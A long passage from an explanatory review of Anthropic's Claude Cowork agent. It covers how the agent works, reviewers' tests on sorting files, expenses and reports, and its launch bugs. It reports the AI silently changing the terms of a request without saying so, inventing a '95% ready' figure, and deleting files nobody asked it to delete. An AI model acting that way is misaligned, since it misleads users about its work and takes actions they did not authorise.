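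The command in the first step also differed slightly from Willison's request. He asked for drafts he had *started* in the last three months, but it selected files that had *changed* in that time, so an old draft with one recent correction would have been included. This may not have affected his three results, and recent changes are arguably a better sign that a draft is still in progress. But Claude didn't mention the substitution in its final answer, and someone who couldn't read the command would have had trouble spotting it.

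Willison then asked, in the same task, for "exciting animated encouragements" to finish the job. Claude made a web page with pulsing rockets, falling emoji, a confetti button, and a progress bar that showed the leading draft as 95% ready, although the run he described included no measurement of readiness.

### What the sidebar showed

The sidebar on the right of the window had sections for the steps, the results and the material in use. Willison's screenshot shows what each one contained:

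| Section | What it listed | In Willison's task |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Steps in the plan, with ticks for finished ones | A note that steps would appear as the task unfolded |
| Artifacts | Files that Claude had produced | The animated web page |
| Context | Folders and connectors in use | The `blog-drafts` folder and web search |
| Working files | Individual files that Claude was using | Three files, including two monthly digests |

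The list of working files gave users some idea of what Claude was reading, which they couldn't have known when they connected the folder. The progress list also made the wait easier, according to *Claude Cowork Review*, an article that retells Claire Vo's X thread. Vo is an experienced head of product at software companies.

Claude wrote the list of steps itself, so a tick meant Claude considered a step finished. Users still had to open the files to check whether the work was good.

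### Why short programs could do office work

Vo asked Cowork for a document about the competitors of ChatPRD, a product she had founded. Claude asked who the competitors were, what the document should cover and who would read it, and then did research on the web. It then wrote and ran a short program, `create-brief.js`, which produced a Word file. The whole job took about five minutes.

As a language model, Claude writes text, including programs that the computer can run to produce files. This method suits Office documents well. A modern Word file is a compressed bundle of text files with labels for headings, paragraphs and other elements, so a program can assemble one without opening Word.

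Claude already used this method in ordinary chat. Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025), an article about the toolkit underneath Claude Code, explains that Claude wrote Python scripts to make spreadsheets, presentations and documents there. Cowork could also go through an intermediate format. When Vo asked for slides, she was briefly alarmed to see Claude making web pages. It made one page for each slide, then combined them into a PowerPoint file.

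Programs are also good at repetition. If Claude typed out new names for 200 photographs one by one, it might skip a photograph or change the format halfway through. A program applies the same rule to all of them, though a mistake in the rule also affects all of them. A program also adds up a column of expenses exactly, which a model may not do without a program.

The main advantage for Anthropic was that it didn't have to build a feature for every job. Rieseberg told Latent Space about a designer at the company who had drawn a new emoji and asked Cowork to animate it. The drawing was an SVG, a picture stored as a written description of its shapes, so Claude could animate it by editing text, without anyone first adding an animation feature to Cowork.

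Claude could also use programs that people already had. The investor Tomasz Tunguz had built dozens of small tools in Claude Code for jobs such as sending email and updating customer records. Cowork read the folder that contained them in eleven steps, and he could then use the tools without a terminal. He imagined companies giving new employees a laptop with Cowork and a set of tools for their job. This would let a few technical people prepare tools for colleagues who couldn't write them.

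But a program only helps with the parts of a job that somebody can reduce to rules. A command could find every draft that Willison had changed since October, but Claude had to read the drafts to judge which ones were nearly finished. Most office tasks combine both kinds of work, and the judgements are worth checking more closely afterwards because they don't follow fixed rules.

According to the unofficial copy of Cowork's instructions, Claude should end nearly every substantial task by checking its work, for example by recalculating figures with a program, comparing versions of a file or looking at a screenshot. Recalculating can catch a wrong total, but qualities such as the tone of an email are harder to check. Anthropic says that having a second model judge them is "generally not a very robust method".

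### Sending messages during a run

Unlike chat, Cowork accepted new messages during a run and queued them. For example, someone who had asked for an expense report could add ten minutes later that it should leave out receipts from a family holiday.

Users could correct Claude this way as well as give it more information. Dan Shipper, the chief executive of Every, coached Cowork while it was trying to edit a Google Doc, though it still struggled. A message couldn't prevent a step Claude had already taken, so it was worth checking the first few steps before leaving the desk.

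People could also run several tasks at once, which was a bigger change of habit than the queue. Shipper thought people without a technical background would need time to adjust, because they had learned from chat to expect an answer within a couple of minutes.

Run times varied. Vo's document took five minutes. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky gave Cowork 320 transcripts and asked for the ten most important themes and the ten most counterintuitive truths, which took 15 minutes, according to Zvi. Shipper's request to sort a month of appointments and compare them with his goals took about an hour.

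Those times reflect the method as much as the size of the job. Claude read Shipper's calendar by scrolling through it in a web browser, which is slow. Rachitsky's task involved far more text, but Claude spent less than three seconds per transcript on average. It probably divided the transcripts up or searched them for useful passages, since reading them all in order would have taken much longer.

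Every's reviewers considered this persistence Cowork's best feature. They thought ordinary chat would have stopped after a few turns to ask Shipper whether to continue.

### Sub-agents

For a large task, Cowork could start sub-agents, separate runs of the model that each handled one part. Anthropic gave the example of a team choosing between four suppliers. The user could ask Cowork to research each supplier's prices, reputation for support and compatibility with other software, and then compare them. With sub-agents, the work would go roughly like this:

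1. The main agent writes instructions for four sub-agents, one per supplier.
2. The sub-agents do their research at the same time.
3. Each one sends back a summary of what it found.
4. The main agent compares the four summaries and writes the answer.

Sub-agents save time by working in parallel, and they also help with the limit on the size of a model's context. The context is all the text in front of the model, including the user's request, the files it has opened and the results of its searches. If a single agent researched all four suppliers, its context would still contain dozens of pages about the first when it reached the fourth.

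The extra text can hurt performance well before the context is full. Zvi relays a Claude Code guide's advice to use only about 30% of the context, because performance gets worse after that. The figure is a rule of thumb, but the decline explains why Anthropic gave each sub-agent a fresh context. The sub-agent for the fourth supplier starts with its own instructions and none of the material about the other three.

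The main agent's context stays small too, because the sub-agents send it only summaries. Anthropic gives the example of a search through years of email in its article on the toolkit. Several sub-agents run different searches and return the relevant excerpts, so the main agent doesn't have to read the full threads.

When a long run nearly fills the context, the toolkit also replaces the earlier messages with a summary. This lets the work continue, but the summary may leave out a detail that Claude needs later. Sub-agents reduce this problem by keeping most of the material out of the main context from the start.

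A sub-agent has only the information in its instructions. If they leave out the size of the team, one sub-agent may return a price for ten people and another a price for fifty. The main agent then has to detect the mismatch. Splitting the work is safest when the parts are independent, as with four suppliers or a folder of unrelated contracts. It works less well for a report in which each chapter depends on the one before.

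Anthropic also suggested using sub-agents to look at a decision from three angles: finances, customer experience and operational risk. This can keep one concern from overshadowing the others, but the three opinions aren't independent, because the same model writes them all and is likely to miss the same things each time.

Users could ask for sub-agents, as in these examples, or leave Claude to decide.

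### Connectors, skills and Claude in Chrome

Willison's task needed only a folder and a web search, but a lot of office work involves other services, which Claude could access through connectors. Each connector offers a set of named actions, such as `search_slack_messages` for Slack, the workplace messaging service. Claude calls the action with search terms, and the connector handles the login, sends the request and returns the results as text. Connectors follow a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, so a developer can link a new service to Claude without Anthropic redesigning Cowork.

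One of Anthropic's examples was a user with a performance review on Friday. Cowork would search Slack, Google Drive and the task tracker Asana for finished work, project updates and feedback from colleagues, then draft notes for the meeting. Without connectors to these services, the user would first have to collect this material in a folder. Cowork could use the connectors that people had already set up for chat, but at launch these connectors often didn't work.

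A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions for a particular kind of work, and sometimes other material, which Claude reads before starting. Anthropic supplied Cowork with a first set of skills for making documents, presentations and other files, and users could write their own.

Kieran Klaassen, who tested Cowork for Every, had one skill for Swiss design and another for 3D printing. He asked for a printable chair in the Swiss style. Claude read both skills, worked out the shape and produced a file for the printer. Klaassen didn't have to explain his taste or the printer's requirements again. Anthropic announced skills at launch and Klaassen had already used them, so Wolpers must have been mistaken when he listed them among the features Cowork still lacked.

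Rieseberg told Every that skills excited him more than any other form of customisation. He had started writing them in place of more rigid connections to outside services, and expected the same skill to give better results as the models improved. Writing a skill takes no programming, so an office worker who can explain to a new colleague how to format the weekly report can write a skill for it. Anthropic later added plugins, which bundle skills, connectors and sub-agents.

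Cowork used Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, for websites without a suitable connector. The extension let it read pages, fill in forms and move between tabs in the user's own browser, where the user was already logged in. For example, Shipper wanted to know how many readers had clicked a button in one of Every's guides. The answer was in PostHog, a service that records what visitors do on a website, and he would normally have asked his head of engineering for it. Cowork opened PostHog in Chrome, found the right page and reported 4,000 clicks.

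A connector was usually the better choice when there was one, because it could fetch a month of appointments without scrolling through the calendar. But the browser worked with almost any site the user could open, including sites that had no connector. It could also serve as a backup. When Every's Gmail connector failed, Claude opened the mailbox in Chrome and found the email there.

Users no longer have to install the Claude in Chrome extension. Anthropic says Cowork now has a browser built into the desktop app and uses it by default unless the user already has the extension.

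## The example tasks and how they turned out

Anthropic's launch post gave three example tasks. Many reviewers tried something like the first, tidying a downloads folder, and a few tried the second, listing expenses from screenshots. Nobody seems to have published a launch test of the third, drafting a report from scattered notes. Most reviewers were journalists or newsletter writers who ran each task once, on their own files, so their results show that Cowork could do a task but give little idea of how often it would succeed.

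### Sorting a downloads folder

In its launch tutorial, Anthropic suggested the request "Organize my Downloads folder. Group by type and project." Type and project are different ways of sorting, so Claude has to decide whether an invoice for a new kitchen goes in a folder of PDFs or a folder about the kitchen. It also has to decide how many folders to make, whether to leave the existing ones alone, and what to do with duplicates and old installers.

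Sorting files by type is easy because a file's name usually ends with its type, such as `.pdf` or `.png`. A short program can sort thousands of files this way without opening any. To sort by project or subject, Claude often has to read the files, which takes longer, uses more of the subscriber's allowance and sends the text to Anthropic's servers.

Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop* shows that a request to sort files by content can produce a sort by type. The user asks Claude to sort more than 180 items on a desktop by their contents. Claude makes five folders, called Screenshots, Photos, Videos, Documents and Projects, which mostly group the items by type. It also removes three empty files and four empty folders, though the user hadn't mentioned deleting anything. The arrangement is usable, and the user can ask for changes afterwards, such as splitting the 75 coding projects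 by programming language, but someone who wanted all the kitchen papers together would have to ask again.

A request that settles these questions in advance might read:

> Sort the loose files in this folder by project. If a file doesn't belong to a project, sort it by type. Leave existing folders alone. Don't delete anything, but put files I probably don't need in a folder called "To review". Show me your plan before you move anything, and save a list of each file's old and new name and location.

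The most detailed test appears in Wondering About AI's *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files in my Downloads*, a newsletter article written while Cowork still ran only on Macs. The author had more than 4,000 files in the folder, about 2,200 of them loose, and asked Claude to group them by type and then suggest subfolders and better names. Claude counted the files, including 805 PNG images, 290 PDFs and 149 videos, and proposed 11 folders. The author approved the plan, and Claude moved the files in a few minutes.

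Claude then suggested subfolders based on file names and contents. It divided the images into groups such as social media posts (203 files) and personal photos (74). It also found 2 GB of outdated installers, including several versions of Zoom, and put them in folders for the author to review. The job took about 20 minutes of the author's attention.

Renaming went less well than sorting. The author asked for better names for files such as "bbbb.docx" and "Untitled (35).png", and Claude renamed 17 documents and 50 images after looking at their contents. The author judged its suggestions about 70% accurate. If that rate held for all 67 files, about 20 ended up with a wrong or misleading name. The author still preferred the new names, which is reasonable when the old ones were like "bbbb.docx". But a wrong name can do more harm than a meaningless one, because people may trust a name like "Lease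 agreement 2024" without opening the file, whereas they have to open "Untitled (35)" to find out what it is.

Other testers got similar results from simpler versions of the task:

- WIRED's reviewer had Cowork sort screenshots into three monthly folders, which took about a minute.
- Tech Brew's reviewer had it sort a chaotic desktop by file type, which it did without disturbing the existing folders. It also renamed all the reviewer's screenshots according to what they showed.
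- Tom's Guide's *I tested Claude Cowork*, from after the Windows release, describes Claude proposing a structure for a downloads folder, waiting for approval, and then sorting and renaming the files within minutes.

In The Sydney Morning Herald's *Hello, Claude* (2026), the technology writer Tim Biggs found that Cowork could sort files into new folders, though it was slower than expected and asked many questions. It had more trouble when he asked it to combine several photo libraries. It copied pictures instead of moving them, mixed up dates and failed to pick out near-identical photos for deletion.

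Biggs didn't explain the trouble with dates, but a photograph often has more than one. The camera records when it took the picture, and the computer records when someone last changed the file. A program that uses the computer's date can put a picture from 2019 in a folder for 2026.

Anthropic's tutorial suggested asking Cowork to find *identical* photos, which a program can do by comparing the data in the files. Two shots taken a second apart look alike to a person but contain different data, so Claude has to judge whether they are similar enough to count as duplicates and which one the owner would want to keep.

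### Checking a sorted folder

The quickest check is to count the files before and after sorting. The number should change only if the user agreed to deletions or Claude added a list. Otherwise, a lower number means files are missing, and a higher one may mean Claude copied files instead of moving them, as it did with Biggs's photos. On a Mac, the Get Info window shows how many items a folder contains, but that total includes any new subfolders.

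In the newsletter test, the author began with 2,200 items and ended with 2,101 sorted files, and the article doesn't explain the difference. The likeliest reasons are harmless, since 2,200 may be a rounded figure or may include folders. An exact file count at the start would have shown whether any were missing.

A count doesn't show whether the files are in sensible places. For that, a user can:

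1. look for five files they know well, without using search;
2. open the folder for leftovers, which is called "Other" in many of these schemes, and see whether anything important is in it;
3. open about ten renamed files and compare the contents with the names.

The list of old and new names in the sample request makes a bad result easier to undo. A reader of the newsletter article complained that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models (cheaper than the Opus model Willison used) had sorted their files terribly and then couldn't put them back. Claude could use a saved list to write a program that reverses each move. Otherwise, it might have to work out the original arrangement from whatever remained in the conversation.

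### Making an expense spreadsheet

Recording expenses depends less on taste than organising folders does, because each receipt has one correct date and total. The difficulty is in reading the receipts. A program can usually extract the text from an emailed receipt, but a screenshot is a picture, so the model has to recognise the figures in it.

Claude also has to make decisions that affect the total, such as whether two screenshots show the same purchase, whether to use the price before or after tax, and what to do with a figure it can't read. It may have to interpret a date such as 03/01/2026, which means 3 January in Britain and 1 March in the United States.

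Tech Brew's reviewer ran the successful test closest to Anthropic's example. Cowork searched the reviewer's email messages and attachments for receipts from the past month, downloaded them into an Expenses folder and added up the spending in a spreadsheet. The reviewer said it was slow but accurate, and didn't say how many receipts there were. Having to find the receipts first made the task harder than Anthropic's example, but reading them was probably easier because many would have contained readable text.

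Biggs had Cowork extract data from photos into a spreadsheet, which also worked. Duke University's Stephen Toback writes in *What Claude Cowork Actually Does* (2026) that he got a clean cover sheet from a PDF receipt, but the app then hung when it lost its connection.

Biggs then tried a more ambitious version, asking Cowork to take 24 receipts from Google Drive and file them in Concur, a website companies use to reimburse employees. Claude assured him this would be easy. It opened Google Drive in the browser, but typed "page_down" into the search box instead of scrolling and selected one file instead of all of them. Biggs gave up and downloaded the receipts himself. Claude then read them and created suitable expense reports in Concur, but couldn't attach the receipts. After half an hour, it left him instructions for uploading them by hand.

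Claude could read the receipts in that test but couldn't move them from one website to another. Anthropic's launch example avoided this problem because the screenshots were already in a folder and Claude could save the spreadsheet there.

### A constructed expense example

The following example is invented, to show what a good request and a proper check look like. An employee has 24 screenshots of receipts from January in one folder. Two of them show the same receipt, and the total on another is too blurred to read. The employee connects the folder and writes:

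> Make a spreadsheet called January expenses from the receipt screenshots in this folder, with one row per purchase. Use these columns: file, date, supplier, amount paid including tax, category, note. Dates are day first. If two screenshots show the same purchase, list it once and name the other file in the note. If you can't read a date or an amount, don't guess. List that file on a second sheet called Problems. Add up the amounts with a formula. Don't change the screenshots.

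The finished spreadsheet should have 22 rows, because 24 screenshots minus one duplicate and one unreadable receipt leaves 22. Three of the rows might look like this:

| File | Date | Supplier | Amount | Category | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| receipt-01.png | 5 Jan 2026 | Hill Street Café | $18.40 | Meals | |
| receipt-02.png | 5 Jan 2026 | Northside Trains | $26.00 | Travel | |
| receipt-07.png | 12 Jan 2026 | Paper & Ink | $64.25 | Supplies | Same purchase as receipt-08.png |

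The "Problems" sheet lists `receipt-19.png`, with the reason that the amount is unreadable.

To check the count, the employee adds the 22 rows, one duplicate and one problem file, and gets 24, the number of screenshots in the folder. If Claude had skipped a receipt without mentioning it, the sum would be 23. The sum could still be right if Claude had left out one receipt and listed another twice, which is why the spreadsheet has a column for file names.

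**Total.** The amounts add up to $1,148.60. Comparing this total with a figure that doesn't come from Claude is a better check than adding the amounts again, because arithmetic is what a spreadsheet is least likely to get wrong. The employee paid for everything with one card, and the card statement shows 23 purchases totalling $1,186.10. The difference of $37.50 exactly matches a taxi fare on the statement, so that fare must be the unreadable receipt.

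The same comparison would catch other mistakes. If Claude had counted the Paper & Ink receipt twice, the spreadsheet would total $1,212.85, which is more than the employee spent. If it had read $18.40 as $13.40, the gap would be $42.50 and would no longer match the taxi fare.

Checking the total won't catch a wrong date, supplier or category, so the employee also has to compare the rows with their screenshots. With only 22 rows, it makes more sense to check them all, which might take ten minutes. If one row is wrong, a random sample of five has only a 23% chance of including it.

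Checking a sample is more useful for long lists. Watch Me AI's *Claude Cowork is Claude Code for the Rest of Us* describes a task from late January in which Cowork was given a client's spreadsheet of more than 500 conferences and asked to visit each website and fill in that year's dates and location. Cowork did so, and without being asked, it also added a column describing its changes and coloured the rows by type of change and by how confident it was. It marked most rows as high confidence, and those the author and client checked were "highly accurate".

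How much the result means depends on how many rows they checked, and the newsletter doesn't give that number. Suppose they picked 30 of 500 rows at random. If a tenth of the rows were wrong, they would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. If one row in 50 was wrong, they would have missed all ten mistakes more often than not. A clean sample of that size therefore makes widespread errors unlikely, but a few people could still turn up to a conference on the wrong day.

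The colours were a good idea, but they record Claude's opinion of its own work. Someone reviewing such a list should check every low-confidence row and a sample of the high-confidence ones, since nobody is likely to look at those again.

### Drafting a report from notes

The report was the most demanding of Anthropic's examples and the hardest to check. To write one, Claude has to decide which notes matter, what order to put them in and how much the reader already knows. It has to deal with notes that contradict each other, perhaps because a plan changed in March and nobody corrected the page from February. It also has to tell decisions from ideas that somebody wrote down and later dropped, and the notes may not show which is which.

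The launch tests most similar to this task started from different material. Vo's document about competitors relied on web research and her answers to Claude's questions. Willison's folder of drafts was closer to a pile of notes, but he wanted recommendations and already knew what the drafts were about.

The Watch Me AI newsletter describes another similar task. The author had a Google Drive folder of free guides to AI products, some of them out of date. Cowork read each guide, checked the product's website for changes and returned a list of updates sorted by priority. It then edited the guides at the author's request. This took the length of a call, and the author thought it would otherwise have taken an afternoon. The test shows that Cowork could combine many documents with outside research, but the newsletter doesn't mention anyone checking the edited guides, so it's unclear how accurate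 the new text was.

A request for a report should supply what the notes lack. For example:

> Using the notes in this folder, draft a two-page report for our director on why the office move is late. She knows the budget but not the problems with the builder. After each fact, put the name of the note it came from. Where notes disagree, use the newer one and tell me. List anything important that the notes don't cover, and don't fill the gaps yourself.

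The file names let the user check the draft in two directions. The first is from the report to the notes, where the user looks up the statements that would cause the most trouble if they were wrong, usually names, dates, sums of money and reasons. This catches invented facts, which can be plausible. The "95% ready" on Willison's page of encouragements was harmless, but "the fit-out is 95% complete" would look like a real figure in a report to a director.

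The second direction is from the notes to the report, and people are more likely to forget it. The user thinks of a few things the report ought to mention and looks for them. Even a careful reader can't tell from the draft alone that it has left out a problem, so this check depends on somebody who knows the subject. The person who took the notes can do it in a few minutes. A manager who gives Cowork a folder of other people's notes would need to send the draft to the people who wrote them.

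Anthropic sensibly promised only a first draft. Even a report with no errors may be too blunt for its reader or give too much space to a minor point, and the user would have to fix such problems in a colleague's draft too.

### Email and cinema tickets

Reviewers also tried jobs outside Anthropic's three examples, and the results depended a good deal on the websites involved. In Gmail, Cowork failed when WIRED's reviewer asked it to archive messages but succeeded when asked to delete messages, which is much harder to undo.

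Tech Brew's reviewer had more than 10,000 messages in Gmail, over 4,000 of them unread, and gave Claude very detailed rules about which to keep. After an hour or two, Cowork had removed about half of the stored data, taking the mailbox from 64% to 31% of its storage limit. The drop isn't evidence that it deleted the right messages. Gmail also counts messages in the bin towards the limit until it permanently deletes them, which suggests that many of these could no longer be recovered. It would be safer to have Claude label the messages it would delete, and let it delete them only after the user has checked a sample.

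Both publications also tested Cowork on planning a trip to the cinema. Tech Brew's reviewer asked for the most central cinema for a group of friends, with seats in the middle rows, and Cowork found a showing that met all the conditions. WIRED's reviewer had it work through a booking, which stopped before payment. A person can conveniently take over at that point because the film, time, seats and price are all on one screen and nobody has spent anything yet.

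### The claim about constant cleanup

Many workers and managers complain that AI tools produce "workslop", output that looks finished but leaves somebody else to fix the mistakes. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks*, Anthropic said this concern was why it had built Cowork as it did. Cowork used the same architecture as Claude Code, and the company argued that software engineers wouldn't trust Claude Code for real products if its output needed constant cleanup.

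The argument is weaker than it sounds, because engineers have better ways of catching mistakes than office workers do. They can run automated tests on a program, and they keep earlier versions so they can undo a bad change. An office worker with a new report has no test to run and may have no earlier version. Engineers trust Claude Code partly because they have these checks, and Cowork's users got the same architecture without them.

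The reviewers' experience partly supports the claim. Correction was a normal part of using the first version, though "constant" would be an exaggeration. Sorting files needed almost no correction, and the receipts and the conference list apparently needed little. Renaming needed more, if about three names in ten were wrong. Work on websites sometimes needed so much that the user ended up doing the job, as Biggs did with his receipts. Tech Brew's reviewer also had to tidy up by hand after Cowork tried to compress some videos.

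None of the reviewers measured the time they spent checking and correcting, which is what the claim is about. In the invented expense example, suppose that typing in a receipt by hand takes two minutes, so 22 receipts take 44. With Cowork, the employee spends five minutes on the request, ten comparing every row with its screenshot and five on corrections. That makes 20 minutes, a saving of 24. A single half-hour struggle like the one with Concur would cancel the saving.

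This comparison assumes that somebody would otherwise have done the work. The downloads test was a job its writer had put off for years and said they would never have done by hand, and the guides in the Watch Me AI test had waited for months. A folder with 20 badly named files is still better than one nobody was going to tidy. Watch Me AI reports days when Cowork "barely worked" but still calls it easily worth $100 a month, partly because it did things that would otherwise not have happened. An expense claim is different, because the employee has to file it anyway and somebody in accounts will read the total.

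## Bugs and missing features

People had trouble with Cowork in January because of bugs, features Anthropic hadn't built yet, and parts of the design that worked as intended but were confusing. Users often couldn't tell which of these they had run into, and the difference mattered because restarting the app might fix a bug but not a missing feature.

Cowork had no access to Claude's memory. When Dan Shipper had it compare a month of appointments with his goals, Claude asked him what his priorities were, which he thought it should have remembered from earlier chats. Every's reviewers couldn't say whether the cause was a bug or a lack of access to memory.

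### What Anthropic had left out

Anthropic's launch tutorial listed the main gaps. Cowork had no projects, no memory, and no way to share a conversation or an artifact. Sessions stayed on the Mac where they started, and users couldn't move between Cowork and chat in the middle of a conversation.

Cowork launched without projects or memory, both of which ordinary chat already had. Projects are workspaces that keep related conversations together with shared files and instructions, while memory carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. According to Anthropic's release notes, Max subscribers had been able to use memory since 23 October 2025. These subscribers were Cowork's first users, and they had to give it information about themselves that chat already remembered.

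Felix Rieseberg told Every that the separate tab was a "construction site", where Anthropic could release changes almost daily without making chat unstable. Keeping sessions on the Mac also let his team launch without first building a syncing system. This was a sensible way to release a product in ten days, but it caused a good deal of inconvenience for users, who were paying at least $100 a month.

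| Missing in January 2026 | What users could do in the meantime | When it arrived in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Keep a separate folder for each piece of work | 20 March |
| Memory | Write preferences and decisions in a file | 20 March within a project, 25 August across chat and Cowork |
| Syncing between devices | Use a folder in iCloud or Dropbox | 7 July, starting with Max |
| Switching between chat and Cowork | Copy a summary of the chat into a new task | From 16 September, with the merger |
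| Sharing | Send colleagues the finished files | Later in the year for projects, on Team and Enterprise plans |

*Claude Cowork Just Got Projects, and It Changes How You Use It* (vibecodehq.pages.dev) gives the date for projects, and Anthropic's release notes give the other exact dates. Individual subscribers still can't share projects.

Toback's workaround was to sync files through iCloud or Dropbox. This copied the finished files to the user's other computers but not the conversation, so the user had to start a new one on each computer. He didn't mention the risk that syncing services also copy deletions, so a file that Claude deleted by mistake on one computer would soon disappear from the others.

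The lack of task sharing was harder to work around. Colleagues could open a spreadsheet that Cowork had made, but they couldn't see the request that produced it, add to the task or run it themselves. Toback thought this was fine for personal work but a real constraint for teams.

### Working without memory

Before Cowork had projects, users had to explain a recurring task from scratch each time. They had to describe the work, point Claude to the right files and specify the format they wanted.

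The remedy was to keep that explanation in the folder. techtiff, in *Claude Cowork explained*, advised users to save plans, templates and notes about their processes as documents, since Claude could read a file but couldn't recall an earlier task. For a monthly report, the file might say:

> The report is for the director and should be at most two pages, modeled on last month's report. Amounts should be in dollars, rounded to the nearest hundred. The report should leave out the warehouse, which has its own report. In January, we decided to count refunds in the month we pay them.

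The user would start each task by telling Claude to read this file and end it by asking Claude to add any new decisions. The last line of the example is the most useful. Most people would remember to ask for two pages, but three months later they could easily forget how they had treated refunds, and the figures for the two months would not be comparable.

Users had to keep such a file up to date, because Claude would follow an outdated instruction as readily as a current one. They also had to remember to mention the file. Anthropic solved the second problem on 10 February by introducing standing instructions, since those for a folder applied whenever Claude worked there.

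A project now does most of this automatically. According to Anthropic's *Organize your tasks with projects in Claude Cowork*, each project has its own instructions, reference material, scheduled tasks and memory. What Claude learns in one project doesn't carry over to another, which matters to someone who works for two competing clients. But a project shares memory with the user's chats outside projects unless the user turns off "Use account memory". The January version had no memory between sessions, which made recurring work such as a monthly report tiresome but kept one client's information out of another's work.

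Scheduled tasks weren't on Anthropic's January list, though people wanted them for jobs such as a morning summary of email. Anthropic added them on 25 February, and at first they ran on the user's computer. *Understanding Claude Cowork's Limitations*, a Graduate School USA lesson for office workers, included advice on when not to rely on them. Since July, they have been able to run on Anthropic's servers when none of the user's devices are online.

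### Connectors that would not connect

The most common bug in the first reviews affected connectors. Claire Vo described it in an X article, "Who is Cowork for, exactly?". *Claude Cowork Review* dates her article to 14 January, but she must have posted it earlier, because The AI Daily Brief's podcast episode *Claude Cowork Is Claude Code for Everyone Else* (2026) quoted it at length on 13 January.

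Vo began with one of the suggested requests on Cowork's opening screen, unchanged, which asked Claude to prepare her for her day. Claude needed access to her Google Calendar. She clicked the button to connect it and signed in to Google, but Cowork didn't recognise that she had signed in. She refreshed the page and restarted the app. Claude seemed to find an action for listing her appointments but couldn't get it to work, so it tried to open the calendar in Chrome. Vo wasn't comfortable with Claude operating her browser just to check her schedule, and gave up.

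The AI Daily Brief reported that another user had the same trouble with the same kind of request. The app showed Gmail, Google Calendar and GitHub (a site where programmers keep code) as connected, but Cowork couldn't properly use them. Every's Gmail connector also failed. These reports are too few to estimate a failure rate, but two of these people had only clicked on a task that Anthropic suggested, which is where a beginner was likely to click first.

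Anyone as reluctant as Vo to let Claude use the browser could export the calendar as a file and put it in the connected folder, or paste the day's appointments into the request. Pasting would have been quicker than restarting the app.

Vo also found Cowork connected to services she hadn't asked it to use. These may have been connectors she had set up earlier for chat. If so, nothing had malfunctioned, but the connections would still unsettle anyone who thought they had given Claude access to only one folder.

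### Tasks that stopped

Cowork sometimes stopped with no explanation. One user quoted by The AI Daily Brief called it "basically unusable" because it stayed on the same screen for several minutes during a task that Claude Code had finished in two minutes.

Toback had a worse problem at Duke University in February. Cowork had already made the cover sheet he wanted from a receipt. Later, while Claude was thinking, he lost his internet connection for a couple of minutes and the app hung. He quit and reopened it, but it timed out each time it tried to reach Anthropic. Restarting the Mac didn't help. He tried steps that a colleague had got from ChatGPT and talked the problem through with Claude on a different computer. In the end he had to clear all the app's stored data.

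According to him, the virtual machine kept running on the Mac while the model, on Anthropic's servers, lost track of the task. That could explain the original hang, but not what came afterwards. Restarting the Mac would have shut down the virtual machine, so the lasting fault was probably in something the app had saved to disk. Toback focused on recovering his data and didn't look for the cause.

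An interruption didn't always end so badly, as Wolpers found when his task survived a server error in January. If a task had stopped, it made sense to try the mildest remedies first:

1. Look in the connected folder to see whether files were still changing. A long task could look frozen when it wasn't.
2. Check the internet connection and the subscription's usage limit, and whether the Mac had gone to sleep. Kuse suggested all three.
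3. Quit the app and open it again.
4. Start a new task, and ask Claude to work out what the old one had finished before it changed anything.
5. Clear the app's stored data only if nothing else worked.

The fourth step required care. If Cowork had stopped after adding a date to the names of 100 out of 200 photographs, repeating the original request might add a second date to those 100. The last step, clearing the data, presumably erased the record of every earlier task, because Cowork kept its session history on the Mac. The finished files were safe as long as they were in an ordinary folder.

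### The PDF, the videos and the Reminders app

Tech Brew's reviewer published the longest list of failures, alongside the successes with receipts and screenshots. The failures seem to have had quite different causes, and so to have needed different fixes, although they look alike in the review.

**An oversized PDF.** The reviewer asked Claude to find a PDF downloaded earlier that day and summarise it in five points. Claude replied only that the PDF was too large and suggested extracting the text "with a CLI tool", meaning a command-line program. This reads like an error message intended for Claude, which could have run such a program in its virtual machine. Instead, Claude passed the advice on to the reviewer, who had bought Cowork to avoid the command line. The reviewer might have solved the problem by replying, "Please do that yourself, then summarise the text," or by splitting the PDF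 into smaller files.

When asked for the main technology news of the past 24 hours, Claude kept returning stories from days earlier, and the reviewer also questioned its choice of stories. Web searches often rank older articles above newer ones, and the date on a page may be the date of its last update. It would have been better to ask Claude to give a publication date and link for each story, so the user could quickly spot old ones, and to leave out any story whose date it couldn't confirm.

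**Slow video compression.** Claude noticed after about 30 minutes that it was making little progress and switched to another method, but one video still hadn't finished after about an hour. Permission problems then stopped it from replacing the originals, so the reviewer had to tidy up by hand. The virtual machine had little memory and probably couldn't use the Mac's video-processing hardware. QuickTime Player, which comes with every Mac, can export a smaller copy of a video and would have been a better tool.

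Claude couldn't add a to-do list to the Mac's Reminders app. Instead, it told the reviewer how to open the app and how to ask Siri. This probably wasn't a bug, since Claude's commands ran in the virtual machine, which had no access to the Mac's apps. The reviewer got the list into Reminders by installing Claude Code, which ran directly on the Mac. On 23 March, Anthropic began previewing a feature that let Claude point, click and open apps on the user's screen, so Cowork could at least attempt such tasks.

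Claude also confused the reviewer's Google accounts, even when the right one was open in a tab. Chrome profiles keep separate logins, so using a profile signed in to only one account would have prevented the confusion. When Claude needed a folder it didn't have access to, it sometimes found the folder and asked for approval, sometimes asked the user where it was, and sometimes gave up. Connecting the folder before starting avoided this problem.

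Errors in sorting email by purpose were harder to fix with a better request. The reviewer asked Claude to label pitches from public relations firms, and it also labelled newsletters. It did better after the reviewer explained the difference, but still missed some pitches. Pitches and newsletters can look alike, since both may come from strangers and promote something, so a few examples of each might have helped more than a definition.

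Every's reviewers found a similar limit in Google Docs. Shipper gave Claude a link to a document and the company's proofreading rules, and asked for corrections as suggested changes. Claude opened the document and switched to suggestion mode, but had trouble selecting the text when it tried to make each correction with find-and-replace. The reviewers blamed Claude's difficulty operating a complicated web page, since it had the rules and could read the document. Users could get around this by downloading the document as a Word file for Claude to edit, or by asking for a list of corrections and making them by hand.

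### Seeing how the work was done

Vo's other two tests produced what she had asked for, but Cowork showed her more of the process than she wanted to see. She described both the research and the document as "fine" in the case of her brief on ChatPRD's competitors. She expected the list of artifacts to contain one Word file, but it also contained `create-brief.js`, the program Claude had written to make that file. She asked why Cowork would show this to someone who had only asked for a document and might not know what the program was.

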